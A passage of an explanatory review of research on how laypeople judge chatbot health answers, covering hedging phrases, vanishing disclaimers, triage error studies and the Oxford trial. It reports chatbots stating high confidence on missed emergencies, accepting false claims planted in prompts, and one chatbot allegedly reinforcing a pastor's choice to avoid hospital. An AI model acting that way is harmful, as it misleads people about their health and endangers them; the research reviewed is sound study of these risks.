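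The experiment doesn't prove this, because the researchers didn't vary clarity on its own. The doctors' answers also differed from GPT-3's in content, spelling and probably effort. A reader could mark down the doctor's reply about headaches for being confusing, looking careless or not answering the question. Shekar and colleagues don't report whether participants put the most trust in the answers they understood best. The survey also recorded only whether participants felt they understood the answers, and nobody tested whether they did.

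In experiments by Reis and colleagues, source labels changed how reliable people found the advice but not how easy they found it to understand. This suggests that ratings of understanding don't simply follow trust, and makes it less likely that people first trusted an answer and then gave it high marks for everything.

Fluency may still help explain why errors go unnoticed, even though readability scores did not differ significantly. The score reflects only the length of words and sentences. The high-accuracy AI answers had the worst average score of the three groups, but participants reported understanding them best.

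Better evidence comes from experiments that change the writing but keep the content the same. Witchel and colleagues did this with spelling and found that five misspellings in a short medical text were enough to lower trust. This shows that the way a text is written can affect trust in it, though spelling is only one part of fluency. Making chatbots write less clearly isn't a useful remedy, because it would probably lower trust in correct answers as much as in wrong ones, and would make both harder to use.

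### Certainty and length

A language model assigns probabilities to the words it could write next. Researchers can use these probabilities to calculate the model's confidence, or the probability it gives to its chosen answer. Users normally see only the text, which can sound certain even when the model's confidence is low.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the gap between the two. They showed 122 Americans answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 (an older Google model) or a version of GPT-4o, with the model's explanation. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice exam questions from ten subjects. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right.

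One way to measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones is to pick one of each at random and check how often the right one got the higher estimate. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own confidence gave 75 to 78%, but participants' estimates gave only 59 to 60%, close to the 56% implied by the trust ratings in the MIT study. The models' confidence therefore contained information about their errors that readers couldn't get from the text.

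Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions. This finding is harder to apply to everyday use, because the researchers picked questions from the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only about half of them right. People used to a more reliable chatbot would naturally guess too high.

In a further experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Answers began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants' confidence rose with the certainty of the wording, but it also rose with length. Longer explanations didn't help them judge the answers. Participants separated right from wrong 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, and the data favored no real difference.

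The MIT participants preferred GPT-3's answers even though these were slightly shorter on average than the doctors', so length can't explain the preference. Physicians who didn't know the source rated GPT-3's answers as no more definitive than the doctors', so certainty is also a doubtful explanation. Length probably matters more with newer chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose answers to questions about drug treatment were much longer than the physicians'.

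Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why models explain doubtful answers so confidently. The first is that developers train models on people's choices between answers, and people tend to choose longer, more detailed ones. The second is that a model writes its explanation after giving its answer, so the most likely continuation is text that supports the answer.

The obvious remedy is to match the wording to the model's confidence, so that "I am not sure" appears when confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by reanalyzing only the estimates for which the wording had happened to fit. In this subset, participants' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so matched wording did more than lower trust. But this only simulated the remedy, since nobody in the experiment used a model that worked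 this way.

### "I'm not sure, but"

People respond strongly to expressions of doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers to trivia questions 4% of the time when the answers began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when they began with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% when they began with "I am certain it's". Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

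Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested such phrases in answers to medical questions. Their 404 participants, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions and could use any source. Most also saw an answer from "AI system A", with links to sources. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and chose four that were right and four that were wrong.

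One group saw the AI's answers unchanged. For a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For a third, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A fourth group had no AI. The researchers added the phrases at random, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to have one.

Kim and colleagues report how often participants agreed with the AI and how often their final answers were correct. With yes-or-no questions and an AI that is right half the time, these two figures are enough to work out how often people accepted right and wrong answers. If *a* is the share of final answers that agreed with the AI and *c* the share that were correct, then

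accepted when right = *a* + *c* − 0.5

accepted when wrong = *a* − *c* + 0.5

The results are approximate, because the published percentages are estimates from a statistical model:

| | Final answers correct | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 64% | 95% | 67% |
| AI, "I'm not sure, but" on half | 73% | 98% | 52% |
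| AI, "It's not clear, but" on half | 68% | 96% | 60% |
| No AI | 74% | 83% | 34% |

For the group with no AI, "agreed" means that they happened to give the same answer that the AI would have given.

The first-person phrases reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 15 percentage points without reducing acceptance of right ones. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.2 to 1.9, while the leaning toward acceptance stayed the same. Both d′ values are rough, because small errors in a percentage close to 100 change d′ a lot. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also attributed the gain in accuracy to less reliance on wrong answers. This is the clearest case of a remedy that helped people tell right medical answers from wrong ones. The impersonal phrases had a weaker, nonsignificant effect on accuracy.

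The researchers placed the phrases of doubt at random, so participants couldn't have used them to tell which answers were wrong. They must have found out some other way, probably by checking. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers with a phrase of doubt and 23% of those without. Searching tends to show whether an answer is right, so even randomly placed doubt can improve accuracy if it prompts people to check.

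The phrases may also have made people more careful in general. Participants in the first-person group were about as accurate on the answers without a phrase (74%) as on those with one (76%). After seeing the system express uncertainty in some answers, they may have stopped assuming the others were correct.

Participants who saw first-person doubt were less willing to use the system in the future (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without the phrases), which is a drawback for a company that might adopt the phrases. One participant complained that the system was "very non-committal". A phrase that appears on half of all answers could also lose its effect over months of use, and the experiment, at about 20 minutes, was too short to test this. Microsoft, where four of Kim's co-authors worked, suggests first-person doubt in its guidance for designers of AI products, but warns that measures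 against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with real users.

### Readers who can't check

Errors may also go unnoticed because many people stop looking for another answer once they have a finished one. Participants without AI searched the internet for 93% of the questions. Those given AI answers that expressed no doubt searched for only 19%, and they were less accurate. This doesn't show that search beats a chatbot in general, because the study was designed so that the AI was wrong half the time.

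Participants in the MIT study tended to agree that they would need to search for more information after reading a low-accuracy answer. But they only had to imagine searching, whereas Kim's participants had to decide whether a search was worth the effort.

Kim and colleagues recorded whether participants clicked the source links that are supposed to make answers easy to check. In the raw data, participants opened at least one link for about a third of the answers, but they reported basing their final answer on their own reading of the linked sources about twice that often. Some may have read only the list of links. One participant said that if a link's title agreed with the AI, "then I assumed it was the right answer".

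Links alone aren't enough to stop people from accepting wrong answers. Every AI answer in the experiment had links, but participants who saw no phrases of doubt still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. The experiment can't show whether links help at all, because it didn't test answers without them.

Doubt is also less useful to someone who can't find the right answer. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments with exam questions, participants saw the model's answer and then gave their own, using only what they knew and what the model had written. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, but the model had been right 39% of the time. Matched wording helped them recognize doubtful answers but didn't make their own answers more accurate. People who rated their knowledge of a subject highly were not clearly better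 at judging the model's answers.

It helped Kim's participants that they could look things up and that their questions had yes-or-no answers, so ruling out one answer gave them the other. On an exam question with four options, doubting one answer still leaves three others. Health questions at home are usually more like the exam. Someone who suspects that a chatbot has misjudged a rash still doesn't know what the rash is, although the suspicion is useful if it leads them to see a doctor.

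An omission is harder to notice than a false statement, because nothing on the page is wrong. GPT-3's advice on taping fingers left out the warning that tape can cut off circulation, and a reader would have to know about that risk already to notice. The completeness ratings in the MIT study fit this explanation. Laypeople on average found the AI answers more complete than the doctors' answers, but physicians didn't, whether or not they knew the source. However, the survey asked laypeople in a single question whether an answer was "complete and satisfactory", so some may have rated how pleasant an answer was rather than how complete.

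Explanations from the AI don't solve the problem, because the same model writes them, and they can make overtrust worse. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* and in Xu and colleagues' experiment with laypeople. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier research in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* and concluded that explanations tend to increase reliance without making people better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

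A second answer from an independent source could reveal an omission, because the reader can compare the two. The evidence for this is indirect. The people in Denecke and Gabarron's survey may have caught more errors because they had just read good advice on the same complaint, but the survey wasn't designed to test that. A second opinion also doesn't help if the reader rejects it. In the lawsuit that Yarza Navarro-Schär describes, people around the Florida pastor urged him to go to the hospital, while ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his decision to stay at home.

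### The disappearing disclaimer

Chatbots used to remind people more often that they weren't doctors. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, collected 500 health questions of the kind people type into search engines, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results. In early 2025 they put every question three times to 17 language models released between 2022 and 2025. Then they counted the answers that included a medical disclaimer:

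| Models released in | Number of models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The decline looks steady in the yearly averages but was less steady among individual models. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, and the published average implies that the other eight models did so in a little over 1%. Most developers' models had nearly stopped giving disclaimers by then. Google's followed in 2025, when Gemini 2.0 Flash included them in 2.1% of answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 included none.

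Disclaimers were less common in answers about emergencies and medication safety, where a mistake would be most dangerous. Across all the models, they appeared in 4.8% and 2.5% of those answers, compared with 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medication.

Sharma and colleagues counted a disclaimer only if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. They didn't count a recommendation to see a doctor, which may be more useful to a worried reader. They also reached the models through programming interfaces, not the public apps. Specific warnings inside the answers have largely disappeared, but according to Zhou and colleagues, ChatGPT and Gemini still display a general line such as "AI can make mistakes" in their apps. Sharma's test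 would not have picked up that line.

The team ran a similar test with medical images and reports that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% for models released in 2023 to 1.05% for those released in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match the results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs, so a simple average of the four models from 2025 would be about 10%.

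Nobody outside the companies knows why they dropped the disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues found that models with better diagnostic accuracy on images included fewer of them, but this correlation doesn't establish the companies' reasons. Pat Pataranutaporn, joint first author of the MIT study, suspects a commercial motive. Quoted in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, he suggests that dropping disclaimers makes people worry less about false medical advice and so increases use. He adds that companies which leave the judgment to users "free" themselves of the obligation to give correct advice. His own study suggests that laypeople are poor at judging these answers.

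### Do warnings work?

Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. They counted disclaimers but didn't test them on readers, so their results can't show whether bringing disclaimers back would change anyone's mind.

Zhou and colleagues tested a much stronger warning on 500 American adults. The comparison group saw only a small line, "AI can make mistakes", at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other participants first worked through a series of cards, each describing one risk of language models with an example from a health conversation. In one example, a user mentions planning a family with "my partner", and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband. These participants had to wait five seconds on each card, rate how important the risk was and say whether they had already known about it. After each set of cards, they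 wrote a short comment. Everyone then read the same five health conversations, with answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Participants who saw the cards were less willing to rely on AI in a difficult health situation, tell it about their health or follow its advice. Cards about health-specific risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Adding an explanation of how language models produce errors had no clear further effect (P = 0.07).

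The cards didn't significantly change how confident participants were in deciding when to use a language model for health information. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, whereas Zhou and colleagues had predicted that the cards would raise it.

However, people can be confident in their decisions without making good ones. Participants weren't asked to judge which answers were right, so the experiment shows a general fall in trust but not whether the cards helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The effect may also be smaller outside an experiment, because participants answered the trust questions soon after reading a list of dangers, and few people would work through such cards before asking about a sore throat.

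The cards may have made people more selective about what they would use a chatbot for. Compared with the small line, the cards weakened people's preference for a language model over web search for medical questions and for help living with a condition such as arthritis, but did not significantly change it for emotional companionship or advice on a healthy lifestyle. Being selective helps, but someone who still asks a chatbot a medical question has to judge the answer.

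The cards also affected some people differently from others. In the comparison group, people who knew less about language models trusted them more, and the cards reduced this gap. Among people who knew more, those who had read the cards were more confident in deciding when to rely on AI. People who don't enjoy thinking hard about problems were less confident if they had read the cards. Zhou and colleagues measured knowledge with only two questions and ran 15 exploratory tests, so some of these patterns could be due to chance.

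Every group in the experiment saw a warning, so the results don't show whether the small line that most chatbot users see, or the older kind of disclaimer inside the answer, has any effect.

### Making people think first

Some researchers try to keep people from accepting AI answers out of habit by making them do something before they can use the answer, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. A program might make users commit to their own answer before it shows the AI's, or make them wait. In a review of this research, Zhou and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance, and so can short lessons on machine learning, permanent disclaimers, highlighting uncertain phrases and removing direct answers. But the effects vary between tasks and between people.

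Reducing overreliance on AI does not necessarily make people better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues also warn that lowering trust can lead people to avoid AI altogether, so that they miss its good advice along with its mistakes. Much of the research they review used tasks in which participants accept or reject a recommendation that is clearly right or wrong. People with a health question often can't verify the answer, so the results may not apply to them.

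Deciding on an answer before seeing the AI's probably helps most when people already know something about the problem. In the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, fewer doctors deferred to the AI when they made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. A layperson who has no idea what a rash might be has little to base an answer on. Prompting laypeople to check the AI's answer may help more than prompting them to reflect, and the first-person phrases in Kim's experiment seem to have worked by prompting such checks. Yarza Navarro-Schär considers it largely unresolved which signals of reliability work in everyday medical practice, and whether older users need different ones.

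### Review by a physician

Shekar and colleagues recommend that, "at the minimum", a physician stay involved to filter out inaccurate information and inappropriate advice before it reaches patients. This safeguard doesn't depend on readers noticing errors. A physician could do this where AI is used to answer patients' messages, and the paper notes that Stanford Health Care, UC San Diego Health and UW Health in Wisconsin were among the first organizations to use it that way.

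The MIT study didn't test physician review. Some participants read that the answers came from a "doctor assisted by AI", but no doctor had corrected the AI answers they saw. The label did not raise trust, although Shekar and colleagues had expected people to value the combination. They conclude that trust would probably depend on exactly how the doctor and AI work together.

This result means that patients might undertrust answers that a doctor has checked. Review can still make answers safer, even if it doesn't make them more popular. A more specific label, such as one saying that a named doctor has read and approved the reply, might work better than a vague "assisted by AI", but the experiment included only the vague one.

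Physician review improves AI answers but doesn't make readers better at judging them, so it works only as well as the reviewer does. Physicians can also follow wrong AI suggestions, especially when they haven't formed their own view of the case. In the MIT study, they judged the same AI answers more harshly when they knew AI had written them, so a reviewer who knows a draft's source might catch more errors or might reject good drafts out of prejudice. Shekar and colleagues raise this problem and want designers to pay attention to how doctors evaluate AI. Review also doesn't reach people who ask ChatGPT about a symptom on their own, because no physician sees the answer first.

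## How often are the chatbots of 2026 wrong about health?

The risk to people who ask a chatbot on their own depends heavily on how often it is wrong. Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to hold for newer language models, and suggest that answers could become harder to judge as models improve. The natural objection is that tests of a 2022 model reveal little about how often a 2026 chatbot is wrong.

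Both positions can be right, because one is about how readers judge wrong answers and the other is about how many wrong answers they get. The MIT study measured readers' judgment, not how often today's chatbots are wrong.

A user's safety depends far more on how often the chatbot is wrong than on the user's ability to spot bad answers. In the experiment without labels, participants accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers and 95% of the high-accuracy ones as valid. Suppose people accept every chatbot's answers at these rates. If 44% of the answers are bad, as in the MIT study, then about 42% of the answers people accept are bad. If only 5% are bad, then about 4.6% of the accepted answers are bad.

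Error rates reported in tests published in 2026 range from about 3% to more than 80%. The range is wide mainly because researchers asked the chatbots different questions and defined errors differently.

### Missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested its triage, or advice on how urgently someone needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 cases, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They varied details such as the patient's race and sex and whether a friend had played down the symptoms, which gave 960 prompts. ChatGPT Health, which ran on a version of GPT-5-mini at the time, had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring the problem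 at home to going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct level using clinical guidelines.

ChatGPT Health advised less urgent care than the patient needed in 33 of 64 replies about emergencies (52%). The replies covered only two conditions. In 28 of 32 replies about an asthma attack that four uses of a rescue inhaler had not relieved, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It gave the same advice in 5 of 32 replies about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

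In a separate test with stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery, ChatGPT Health did not under-triage the patient in any of its 128 replies. Pooling the two tests would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%, so the 52% figure depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. ChatGPT Health also advised 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it sent none of them to the emergency department.

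Ramaswamy and colleagues think another failure may be the most serious. One patient said they had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 replies when the message described only symptoms and history, but never when the same message also included normal test results.

The paper cites the MIT study as evidence that patients act on AI advice "regardless of its quality", but the MIT participants only rated what they would do.

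An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the triage study did not represent how people use ChatGPT, according to Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", as Healthcare Brew (2026) reports. People with an emergency will still ask it despite that disclaimer, but researchers can test whether the study reflected real use.

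Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency cases, the results depended on how the researchers asked:

| Question | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
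| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One of four letters | 21% |

In free text, the models' advice in every missed emergency was to see a doctor soon, and much of that advice was conditional. For ketoacidosis without test results, the advice was to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Two language models then sorted the replies into the four levels by the main recommendation alone, so this conditional advice often counted as a miss.

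OpenAI's complaint is therefore partly justified. The format can triple the rate, and a test that ends after one message can't measure what a chatbot would advise once the patient reports back. But the more natural format produced more misses than the original prompt, and the chatbots did badly on the asthma case without test results in every format. The physician who audited a sample of the replies didn't agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department, so some of the replies counted as errors may reflect disagreements between doctors. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself.

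### Questions designed to mislead

Another figure, that half of chatbots' health answers are "problematic", comes from a study that Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, though they questioned the chatbots in February 2025. They asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions in each of five categories: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance (Patient Safety Learning, 2026). They worded the questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation or advice that a patient should not follow. Two experts in each category rated the answers, finding 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic (HealthDay, 2026).

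The study was a stress test on subjects where misinformation is common. It is relevant to someone who has just read about a miracle diet and asks a leading question about it. The error rate for a plain question about a sprained ankle is probably lower, but the study didn't measure it.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested how often language models accept false medical claims in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They gave 20 models 3.4 million prompts containing fabricated claims, based on hospital discharge notes, invented cases and social media posts, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The models accepted the false claim about 32% of the time, and almost 47% of the time when the claim appeared in a realistic discharge summary, according to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*.

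In this study, a model errs when it accepts a falsehood that someone else supplied. This is a risk for doctors whose software summarizes patients' records and for users who paste in social media posts. A user who reports a three-week cough hasn't supplied a falsehood, so the 32% doesn't measure her chance of getting a wrong answer. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Girish Nadkarni, who co-wrote this study and the ChatGPT Health test, wants safeguards that check medical claims before a model presents them as fact.

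### From possible causes to a final diagnosis

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models ranged from older ones such as GPT-4o to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They had to pick out all the plausible diagnoses, choose tests, make a final diagnosis and plan the treatment. Medical students marked the answers against the manual's key.

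The models did worst at listing plausible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis), with failure rates often above 80%. But when they had all the relevant information, all 21 reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where several of the researchers work.

The 80% failure rate makes the models look less accurate than they were, because an answer failed if it missed one correct option or included one wrong one. For example, a model failed if it named only four of five plausible diagnoses, or if it named all five and added a sixth. Accuracy averaged across all question types was between 81% and 90%. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, so some of the models may do better in normal use. No physicians took the same test, so it is hard to say how bad an 80% failure rate is.

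The weakness still matters for laypeople, who usually ask when they have a few symptoms and no test results. Rao and colleagues believe that language models settle on one answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open. A chatbot that settles too early could leave out a dangerous explanation for a headache.

### Everyday health questions

In June 2026, news outlets reported that chatbots answer health questions accurately about three-quarters of the time (for example, KTVU's *Here's how often AI ‘doctors’ get things wrong, according to human experts*). The figure comes from a competition described in *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). In autumn 2024, 34 students and staff at Penn State University submitted 212 chatbot answers to real or imagined health questions. The answers came from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama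 3, so the June 2026 headlines were about models from 2024 or earlier.

Nine physicians rated the answers, with one physician rating each answer. An answer counted as accurate if its validity was rated at least 3 ("average") on a scale from 0 to 5, and 76.2% met this standard. An answer counted as harmful if its harm was rated 3 or more, and 32.7% did. More answers were harmful than inaccurate, so at least 8.9% were both accurate and harmful by these definitions.

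The competition may have attracted unusually bad answers, because one of the prizes was $1,000 for the most harmful entry. About two-thirds of the answers also came from a single model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o did better, with 84.6% of its answers accurate, but that figure is based on only 26 answers. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* adds that the error rate was roughly double that of human physicians. No physicians answered the competition's questions, so that comparison uses results from different tests.

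Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested much newer models in July 2026. They put 150 questions about lungs and breathing, written as a patient or carer would ask them, to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. A panel of clinicians had written a standard for each answer in advance, including the errors that could plausibly harm a patient. Two respiratory physicians then rated the answers without knowing which model had produced them:

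| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answers | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety errors | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Under-triage, all questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage, high-risk questions | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |

Even the best model under-triaged four of the 50 high-risk questions, which described patients who needed emergency care immediately. Xiao and colleagues deliberately made a third of the questions high-risk, and say this mix doesn't represent what patients usually ask. If emergencies are rarer in everyday use, the overall rates there would probably be lower.

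The researchers also repeated every question in a new conversation some days later. ChatGPT-5.5's two answers were clinically consistent 94% of the time and Grok 4.1's about 85%. Someone who got acceptable advice the first time could therefore get worse advice by asking the same question again.

Even common errors are not always dangerous. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, reviewers checked 44 answers about a wrist injury and found something inaccurate or misleading in eight, but nothing potentially harmful. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four of the eight flawed answers, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none.

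### Why the rates can't be averaged

An average of these results would not estimate anyone's risk, because the word "error" means something different in each test:

| Test | What the models got | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, emergencies | Written cases of two conditions | Care less urgent than the emergency department | 52% |
| Five chatbots, *BMJ Open* | Questions worded to invite misinformation | A "somewhat" or "highly" problematic answer | 50% |
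| 21 models, *JAMA Network Open* | Textbook cases | Any mistake in a list of possible diagnoses | Often above 80% |
| 20 models, *The Lancet Digital Health* | Prompts containing a false claim | Accepting the claim | 32% |
| Four models, Penn State | Questions from a competition | Validity below "average" | 24% |
| Three models, respiratory questions | Patients' questions, one-third high-risk | A major safety error | 3–10% |

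The same answers can produce error rates that differ severalfold, depending on what counts as an error. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which 21.6% of Claude's answers to patients' questions were problematic and 5% were unsafe. For Llama, the figures were 43.2% and 13%.

Experts also disagree about individual answers. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), ten psychiatrists rated ChatGPT's answers accurate 78.9% of the time, but agreement between the raters was slight, so a different panel could have produced a noticeably different percentage. Studies can't measure this disagreement when only one physician rates each answer, as at Penn State.

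Neither the *BMJ Open* study nor the *JAMA Network Open* study estimates how often an ordinary user gets a wrong answer, although the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described both as "designed as real-world tests". One used questions meant to strain the chatbots, and the other used textbook cases. An estimate would need a random sample of real conversations, which none of the tests in the table had. It would also need to include users' mistakes. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots in an Oxford trial identified far fewer conditions when people described the cases to them.

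### Where accuracy has improved

Comparing models on the same test avoids most of these problems, and newer models generally do better. In *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, a 2023 test with 37 emergency department patients, ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe triage advice in 41% of cases and ChatGPT 4.0 in 22%. Rao and colleagues found that newer models usually beat older ones from the same developer. On their combined score, which runs from 0 to 1, models built for step-by-step reasoning averaged 0.76 and the others averaged 0.67.

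Under-triage was 5 to 13% in the respiratory test of July 2026, which looks like a further large improvement on 2023. But part of the difference could come from the cases, since every patient in the 2023 test had already gone to an emergency department.

AI has also outperformed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. On real emergency cases from Boston's Beth Israel Deaconess hospital, an AI model made the correct diagnosis at triage 67% of the time, while two doctors were right 50 to 55% of the time, according to SAN's *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests*. The researchers don't think this justifies replacing doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). One of them doubted that the model would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in the hospital.

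OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside HealthBench, its own benchmark for health AI, which includes emergency triage. Rao and colleagues distrust benchmarks of this kind because developers use language models to make them, which raises doubts about how realistic they are. The asthma results also suggest that a product developed alongside such a benchmark can still handle a particular emergency badly.

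### Fewer errors, or errors that are harder to catch?

One view is that the problem shrinks as models improve. The other is that the remaining errors become more dangerous, because they are rare, well written and surrounded by good advice. A simple calculation helps to weigh the two. If a chatbot makes *e* errors in 100 answers and readers catch a share *h* of them, the number that get through is

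*e* × (1 − *h*)

Suppose an older chatbot makes 20 errors in 100 answers. The MIT participants rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers, and at that rate readers would miss about 17 of the errors. If a better chatbot makes five errors, readers would miss at most five, even if they stopped catching errors altogether. That is still fewer than the roughly eight they would miss from the older chatbot if they caught 58% of its errors, as participants did with the cruder mistakes in Denecke and Gabarron's survey.

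However, the calculation is per answer, and people may ask a better chatbot more questions. Someone who asks 400 questions at the lower error rate accepts 20 errors, more than someone who asks 100 at the higher rate. People may also bring the chatbot more serious problems or stop checking with a doctor. Total harm could then grow even as the error rate falls.

Some evidence suggests that the remaining errors are hard to notice. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked the chatbots to state their confidence in each triage decision. The chatbots missed 23 emergencies and reported high confidence in each of those decisions. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings overall, so their stated confidence couldn't have helped a user spot the errors. Tiller and colleagues warn of "authoritative-sounding but potentially flawed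 responses" in BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026).

Crude mistakes may also be disappearing faster than omissions. In October 2026, Illingworth asked four chatbots the question that had earlier led a man to replace table salt with toxic sodium bromide (*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, 2026). None of them repeated the mistake, but Illingworth was concerned about what their otherwise good answers left out. This was one person's informal test, but it fits with Denecke and Gabarron's finding that people catch blatant errors more easily than gently worded ones. If developers remove the blatant errors first, readers will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

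None of these researchers tested whether the same readers catch a smaller share of errors from a newer model than from an older one. There is therefore stronger evidence that errors have become rarer than that they have become harder to catch.

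## What happens when people act on a chatbot's health advice?

The MIT participants rated written answers, and in most tests of newer chatbots, researchers type the questions and grade the replies. A University of Oxford trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, comes much closer to showing what people decide after describing a problem to a chatbot in their own words.

### The Oxford trial

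Between August and October 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being a patient at home (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). Each participant got up to two of ten fictional cases, ranging from a common cold to a blood clot in the lungs. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The descriptions also covered the patient's daily life and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

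They then chose the level of care the patient needed, from five options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each case, and four others had listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the case. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from that list.

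The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home. Each group supplied 600 responses.

The researchers also tested the models without participants, giving them the full text of the cases. On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

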